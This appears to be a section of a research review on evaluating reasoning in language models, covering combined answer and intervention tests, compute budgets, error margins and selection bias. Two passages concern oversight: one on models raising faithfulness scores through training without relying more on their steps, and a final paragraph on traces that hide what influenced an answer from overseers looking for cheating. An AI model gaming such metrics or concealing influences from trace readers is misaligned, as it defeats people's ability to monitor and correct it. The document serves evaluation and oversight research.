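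The studies' findings can't simply be combined, because they come from different models. Wen and colleagues' evidence that RLVR produces more valid traces comes mainly from a 32B model, and they didn't test whether its answers depended on those traces. Yu and colleagues did test this kind of dependence, in much smaller models, but not whether RLVR let those models solve problems they previously couldn't solve in hundreds of attempts. Running all three measurements on the same model before and after RLVR would show whether the additional correct answers come from newly solvable problems, whether their traces are valid, and whether the answers depend on those traces.

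## Combining both kinds of evaluation and what it costs

A developer who wants to know whether a new version of a model reasons better than the old one can use the same set of questions to measure answers, steps and reliance.

### A combined procedure

1. State the claim, and say what result would count against it. "The new version reasons better" is too vague to test. "It solves more new competition problems, and its answers depend on its written steps at least as much as before" is specific enough. Kim and Kim advise evaluators to write down what each intervention should change or preserve, and what response they expect, before they look at any output.
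2. Fix the questions and the budgets. Both versions get the same 500 new questions, the same token limit, the same number of attempts and the same tools. Nwadike and colleagues recommend that benchmarks come with a program that generates new questions from unreleased seeds.
3. Score the answers and the confidences. Average the accuracy over several runs with one extraction rule, and report calibration error alongside average confidence and AUROC.
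4. Check the steps behind right and wrong answers alike. Test the checker first on solutions with planted errors and correct final answers, because judges often miss those.
5. Intervene on a random subsample. Draw it from all 500 questions, not just the ones the model solved. Change a written value, predict the answer that should follow, and add a control edit that leaves the meaning alone. Try the same edits on known cases for each version to learn how often they miss real reliance.
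6. Report each result separately, with its margin of error. An evaluator who compares many models or many kinds of edit will find some "significant" differences by chance. *ICE* adjusts for this with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false findings among those reported.

Kim and Kim also propose an intervention for step 5 that changes the evidence instead of the written steps. The evaluator stops a model partway through a problem and makes four copies of its unfinished work. The first copy receives information that contradicts the model's current hypothesis, the second receives information that confirms it, the third receives irrelevant information, and the fourth receives nothing. Only the first should revise its reasoning, and only the part that the new information contradicts. This helps distinguish a model that revises its ideas from one that keeps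 trying until something works. It doesn't measure causal reliance, since a trace that the model never revises can still determine the answer.

### Reading the results together

Each combination of answer score and causal reliance has more than one explanation.

| Answer score | Causal reliance | Possible explanations | What would help to separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | The model solves more problems by writing out its work, or it improved for another reason and also got worse at repairing edits | Known cases for each version, and reliance on the newly solved questions |
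| Up | Flat | Better calculation inside the network, a shortcut, better written steps, or reliance that was already near its maximum | Step checks, changed questions, and the starting level of reliance |
| Flat | Up | The model uses its trace more but writes no better steps, or any edit now disturbs it more | Step checks and control edits |
| Flat | Flat | No change, a change too small to detect, or changes that cancel out | Margins of error and results by type of question |

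A higher score with flat reliance isn't necessarily a bad result. Xin's largest models followed an edited step at least 97% of the time, so their reliance could hardly increase. If such a model's score rises, the gain could come entirely from writing more valid steps.

Accuracy and reliance can both rise for unrelated reasons. If reliance rose only on questions that the old version already solved, something else probably explains the new right answers.

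Averaging the two measures hides these differences. Suppose the old version has an accuracy of 60% and a reliance of 70%. One new version raises only accuracy, to 72%, and another raises only reliance, to 82%. Both average 71%, but the first gives more right answers, while the second's answers depend more on its trace. Kim and Kim accept that a combined score can be useful for comparison, as long as it comes after the separate results and doesn't replace them.

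A composite can also help predict a specific skill. Basu and Chakraborty multiply their step-removal score by 1 minus a sycophancy rate, which is how often a model agrees with a wrong answer attached to its own reasoning. Across 11 models, the product correlated at 0.66 with how often the model spotted a planted arithmetic error, compared with 0.44 for the step-removal score alone. But rejecting a wrong answer and spotting a wrong number are similar skills, so the sycophancy rate may account for much of the improvement.

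They also sort models with a grid like the one above, but theirs describes one model rather than a change between versions. One axis is how much writing a trace raises accuracy, with a threshold of 20 points, and the other is how often removing a sentence changes the answer, with a threshold of 20%. None of the 22 model-task pairs had steps that mattered but a trace that didn't help. Basu and Chakraborty take this empty cell as support for the grid because they reason that steps that matter must also help. But Lanham and colleagues' LogiQA results are a counterexample, since truncating the trace often changed the answer although writing one barely raised accuracy.

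### Levels of evidence or different kinds

In their May 2026 guide, Nwadike and colleagues sort the evidence for reasoning claims into levels. Level 0 covers only final answers. At Level 1, researchers also publish the traces but don't test them. At Level 2, a program, proof checker or judge checks the steps. Where feasible, Nwadike and colleagues also recommend intervening on the steps and measuring accuracy under a series of token limits. They would describe a benchmark that can't support any of these checks as a test of task performance, not as strong evidence of reasoning.

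Kim and Kim (November 2026) regard answers, traces, step quality, computing budgets and comparisons with people as complementary kinds of evidence. They say each supports a different claim and none is a more complete version of another.

The pens problem supports Kim and Kim on this point. The recalled answer would pass a Level 2 check but fail an intervention, while the response with cancelling errors would fail the Level 2 check but pass the intervention, so no single ordering fits both. The disagreement is fairly small, however, because Nwadike and colleagues add interventions to Level 2 rather than making them a Level 3. Their levels are still convenient labels for how much testing a published result involved.

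The other addition, accuracy under several token limits, needs more care. Nwadike and colleagues summarize it as an average over K limits:

AUC = (1/K) Σ accuracy at limit b_k.

Suppose one model scores 20%, 50% and 80% at limits of 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000 tokens, and another scores 80% at all three. Their averages are 50% and 80%. The second model may reason more efficiently, but a model that had memorized the answers would get the same result. The average is still an outcome-level measure, so distinguishing efficient reasoning from memorization requires new questions or an intervention.

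### A worked budget

Interventions are expensive because the model has to write again after every edit. Suppose each of the 500 traces has ten steps, and the evaluator generates five new continuations for each step. That takes

500 × 10 × 5 = 25,000

further generations for each version of the model. Doing the same for 100 randomly chosen questions takes 5,000. A control edit for every step would double both figures.

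If each trace has 2,000 tokens and the steps are equally long, a continuation that rewrites a step and everything after it averages 1,100 tokens. The full test needs 27.5 million tokens, compared with 1 million for one set of original responses. At an assumed $10 per million tokens, the original responses cost $10, the full test costs $275, and the test on 100 questions costs $55.

The smaller test is less precise, but how much less depends on how similar the results within a question are. Continuations from the same question tend to agree, so 5,000 of them carry less information than 5,000 independent results would. With n questions, m results per question and a correlation of ρ between results from the same question, the standard error of a rate p is

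√( p(1 − p) / (n·m) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ) ).

The table gives 95% margins of error for a reliance rate of 50%, in percentage points.

| Plan | Generations | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 questions, 10 steps, 5 continuations | 25,000 | ±0.6 | ±2.0 | ±4.4 |
| 100 questions, 10 steps, 5 continuations | 5,000 | ±1.4 | ±4.6 | ±9.8 |
| 500 questions, 10 steps, 1 continuation | 5,000 | ±1.4 | ±2.3 | ±4.4 |

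Cutting the questions from 500 to 100 multiplies the margin by √5, or about 2.2, in every column. The last plan uses the same amount of compute as the second and is more precise whenever results within a question are correlated. At ρ = 0.2, it is nearly as precise as the full test with a fifth of the compute. However, one continuation per step is too few to measure how often a particular step matters. If someone has to work out the expected answers by hand, 100 questions may be the practical limit.

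Comparing two versions takes more data than measuring one. If the two results are independent, the margin of error on their difference is √2 times as large, so the second plan's ±4.6 points becomes ±6.4. That plan could easily miss a real change of five points, and correcting for the diagnostic's errors widens the margin further.

Ten steps is also a low estimate for a reasoning model. Bogdan and colleagues studied only 20 traces, but the traces averaged 144 sentences each, and generating 100 continuations per sentence comes to about 288,000 generations.

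### Prices of different tests

Basu and Chakraborty keep costs down by asking for an answer immediately after each edit, so the model writes very little. A trace of n sentences takes 2n + 3 calls: n with one sentence removed, n with one sentence alone, and three with the sentences shuffled. A typical six-sentence trace takes 15 calls, so 500 questions take about 7,500. They report costs of $1–2 per model per task and less than $150 for all their tests on 16 models.

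Unlearning is at the other extreme, because it trains a separate copy of the model for every step. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* gives average times on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, for three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The last column scales these times up to 500 questions.

| Test | Time per question | Time for 500 questions |
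|---|---|---|
| Truncation | 0.04 seconds | 22 seconds |
| Inserted mistake | 3.9 seconds | 32 minutes |
| Paraphrase | 5.4 seconds | 45 minutes |
| Comparing which input words influence the trace and the answer | 5 minutes | 42 hours |
| Unlearning | 20 minutes | 167 hours |

At an assumed $2 an hour for the processor, unlearning on 500 questions would cost about $330, even for these small models.

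The extra spending doesn't necessarily produce a better evaluation. According to the same study, unlearning is hard to apply to mathematics and code, where the same numbers and operators appear everywhere. Training a model to avoid the 36 in the pens trace might make it worse at unrelated sums without removing that step. An unchanged answer is also ambiguous. Tutek and colleagues list three possible reasons: the training failed to remove the reasoning the model used, the model had another valid route to the answer, or the trace was unfaithful.

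Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give evidence in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* that comparing a model's internal states is not a cheaper substitute for intervening on them. They used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's activations into many features that each ideally correspond to one concept, to record which features were active when five open-weight models answered directly and when they answered after a reasoning trace. Then they removed the features common to both and measured how far the answer's probability fell.

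Removing the shared features had a large effect, while removing the same number of other active features had almost none. But the amount of overlap only weakly predicted the size of the effect. Cases with above-median overlap were only 8% more likely than average to show an above-median effect. The comparison needed few resources and identified which features to test, but measuring their effect still required removing them.

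### Realistic problems or known answers

Artificial tasks make it easy to know which steps an answer should depend on, but a model may behave differently on ordinary problems. Basu and Chakraborty wrote 100 arithmetic problems with three or four chained operations. Removing a sentence changed GPT-OSS-120B's answer 43% of the time on these problems and 10.9% of the time on GSM8K. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the figures were 18% and 3.6%. An evaluator who used only the artificial problems would have overestimated how often a single sentence matters on GSM8K by about four to five times.

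The evidence within a problem also matters. For three models, including these two, removing a sentence changed the answer 3–18% of the time on invented reviews with one clear cue, and 28–35% of the time on reviews with conflicting cues, such as terrible acting and a beautiful story.

Templates offer a compromise. With the ones Mirzadeh and colleagues made from GSM8K, a program can compute the correct answer after any change to the numbers, and the problems still read like school exercises. To measure the diagnostic's error rate, the evaluator still needs some cases in which it is known what the model actually relies on. Those cases should match the real questions as closely as possible in length and subject.

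### Questions that drop out of the test

Many diagnostics apply only to some of a model's responses, and excluding the rest can change the result. *FaithCoT-Bench* reports that experts labelled 86% of the traces with right answers faithful, compared with 74% of all traces. A study of only the right answers would have overestimated overall faithfulness by 12 percentage points.

Selecting confident answers probably has a similar effect. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) measured how much an answer depended on steps that shouldn't have supported it. Models tended to be less certain of answers that depended more on such steps (correlations between 0.48 and 0.88).

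The bias is worse when two versions solve different questions. Suppose a test has 100 questions, and that both versions rely on their traces 40% of the time on easy questions and 80% of the time on hard ones. The old version solves 50 easy questions and 10 hard ones, so its reliance on solved questions is

(50 × 0.4 + 10 × 0.8) / 60 ≈ 47%.

The new version solves the same 50 easy questions and 22 hard ones, which gives

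(50 × 0.4 + 22 × 0.8) / 72 ≈ 52%.

Measured reliance rises by more than five points even though both versions have the same reliance within each kind of question. Testing both versions on the same random sample, including the questions they get wrong, avoids this.

The unlearning test has a stricter filter. As Zaman and Srivastava note, it keeps only questions for which the model gives the same answer with and without a trace. Wang and colleagues use the same filter so that their measure excludes the accuracy gain from writing a trace. But it removes the questions on which the trace changed the answer, which are the ones where the trace most clearly mattered. In Mehrafarin and colleagues' experiment, Llama 3.1 8B solved only 8.7% of the GSM8K problems without a trace, so the filter could keep at most those problems, plus any where the model gave the same wrong answer both times.

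Some responses have no steps to test. Basu and Chakraborty exclude traces with fewer than two sentences, which left only about 20% of Qwen3.5-397B's responses on the sentiment test. An evaluation should report how many responses it excluded and why, because a model that stops writing steps may be the one whose mechanism changed most.

### Hidden traces and closed weights

The choice of test also depends on what the developer makes available.

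| What the evaluator can use | Tests this allows |
|---|---|
| Text of the trace and answer | Accuracy, stated confidence, step checks, asking again with a sentence removed |
| Continuing from an edited trace | Inserted mistakes, resampled steps |
| Token probabilities | Truncation scores such as CIR, the True-Thinking Score |
| Weights | Patching, steering, removing features, unlearning |

Nwadike and colleagues regard closed weights as a practical reason to evaluate written traces, since outside researchers can apply the same method to any model that shows its steps. But developers can withhold the steps too. OpenAI doesn't release o4-mini's raw reasoning, so Basu and Chakraborty removed sentences from its visible response instead. The model could also do more hidden reasoning before answering each edited version. Their high score for o4-mini therefore isn't evidence about the hidden reasoning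 that OpenAI trained.

An assessor with access to the hidden traces and weights could run every test in the table. Readers would still need the results of the controls and known cases to judge the findings, so an agreement that let the assessor publish only a headline rate would lose much of the benefit of that access.

### Training on a diagnostic

A developer who finds low reliance may want to raise it through training, as Yu and colleagues did by adding CIR or SR to the reward. But the model may learn to raise the score in ways that have little to do with reliance.

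*Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* tested how gains on one test carry over to others. The researchers sampled 40 traces for each question and scored them with one test. They then trained the model on the highest-scoring trace, in some runs by contrasting it with the lowest-scoring one. Training on the inserted-mistakes test worsened results on the paraphrase test in 8 of 12 set-ups. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, it improved results on the other text-editing tests in only 7 of 18 comparisons.

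The researchers also read the traces whose scores had risen most. Eight of them had improved markedly only on the inserted-mistakes test. The model answered all eight questions correctly both before and after training. The main difference was the traces' average length, which fell from 899 to 730 characters. An error probably has more effect in a trace with less repetition, so the score can rise even if the model uses its steps in the same way as before.

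In two other cases, the score on the truncation test rose because the new trace went through the options before stating the decisive fact. The researchers see this as less after-the-fact justification, but it could equally be a change in order, which can also raise CIR.

Training on the unlearning test did improve results on the truncation and dots tests in all 11 set-ups the researchers counted. This is better evidence of a real change, because training did not directly reward higher scores on those two tests.

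Basu and Chakraborty propose a more direct reward, which the model earns if its answer changes when a step is missing. A model could earn it just by learning to change its answer whenever the text looks incomplete. They tried the method on a 1.5B model and report higher average rewards than with correctness alone, but they leave measuring step dependence after training to future work. Anyone who trains on a diagnostic should check the result with at least one different kind of test that was kept out of training.

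### When right answers are enough

Whether it is worth running both kinds of evaluation depends on what the developer wants to claim. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) contrasts two results. In May 2026, a general-purpose OpenAI model solved a famous open problem in mathematics in one attempt, but researchers at Apple had earlier found that models of this kind could fail completely under surprisingly simple conditions. These results are compatible because a proof can be correct no matter how the model found it.

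For many uses, reliable answers on new problems are enough. A programmer who runs a thorough set of tests on a model's code doesn't need to know whether its written plan produced the code. Basu and Chakraborty, who are very critical of written reasoning, accept that users can trust a model's answers if the trace raises accuracy, even when its individual steps seem interchangeable. Money spent on mechanism tests also can't be spent on better outcome tests. The 27.5 million tokens in the worked budget would cover 13,750 more questions, which would cut the margin of error on an accuracy of 50% from ±4.4 points to ±0.8.

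A claim that a model generalizes needs more support than a high score on one kind of problem, but the extra evidence can be mostly outcome-level. If the model will face longer problems or different subjects, testing it on those is more direct than patching its activations on GSM8K. Interventions also need varied questions, because a mechanism found on one set may not operate on another. Interventions are most useful when the evaluator can't sample the conditions of use in advance and has to judge whether the model's method would still work under them.

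Accuracy doesn't show which reasons produced an answer. Basu and Chakraborty found that Claude Opus 4.6-R answered 93.4% of 486 medical questions correctly, but removing a sentence of its reasoning changed the answer less than 2% of the time. Redundancy may explain much of that, as it may for their other low figures. Still, a doctor couldn't tell from the high accuracy, or from a mention of a particular blood result in the trace, whether that result had influenced the diagnosis. Testing this would require changing the blood result in the question and checking whether both the diagnosis and the stated reasons changed accordingly.

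Oversight is even more demanding, because someone who reads traces to catch a model cheating needs them to reveal influences that the model might leave out. A test of ordinary problem solving may never create such a case. High causal reliance on the trace isn't enough either, since a trace can carry a hint's influence to the answer without mentioning the hint. The evaluator has to plant known influences and measure how often a reader detects them, as METR did. These cases should be hard to detect, because an overseer is most likely to miss a shortcut that comes with a plausible argument.
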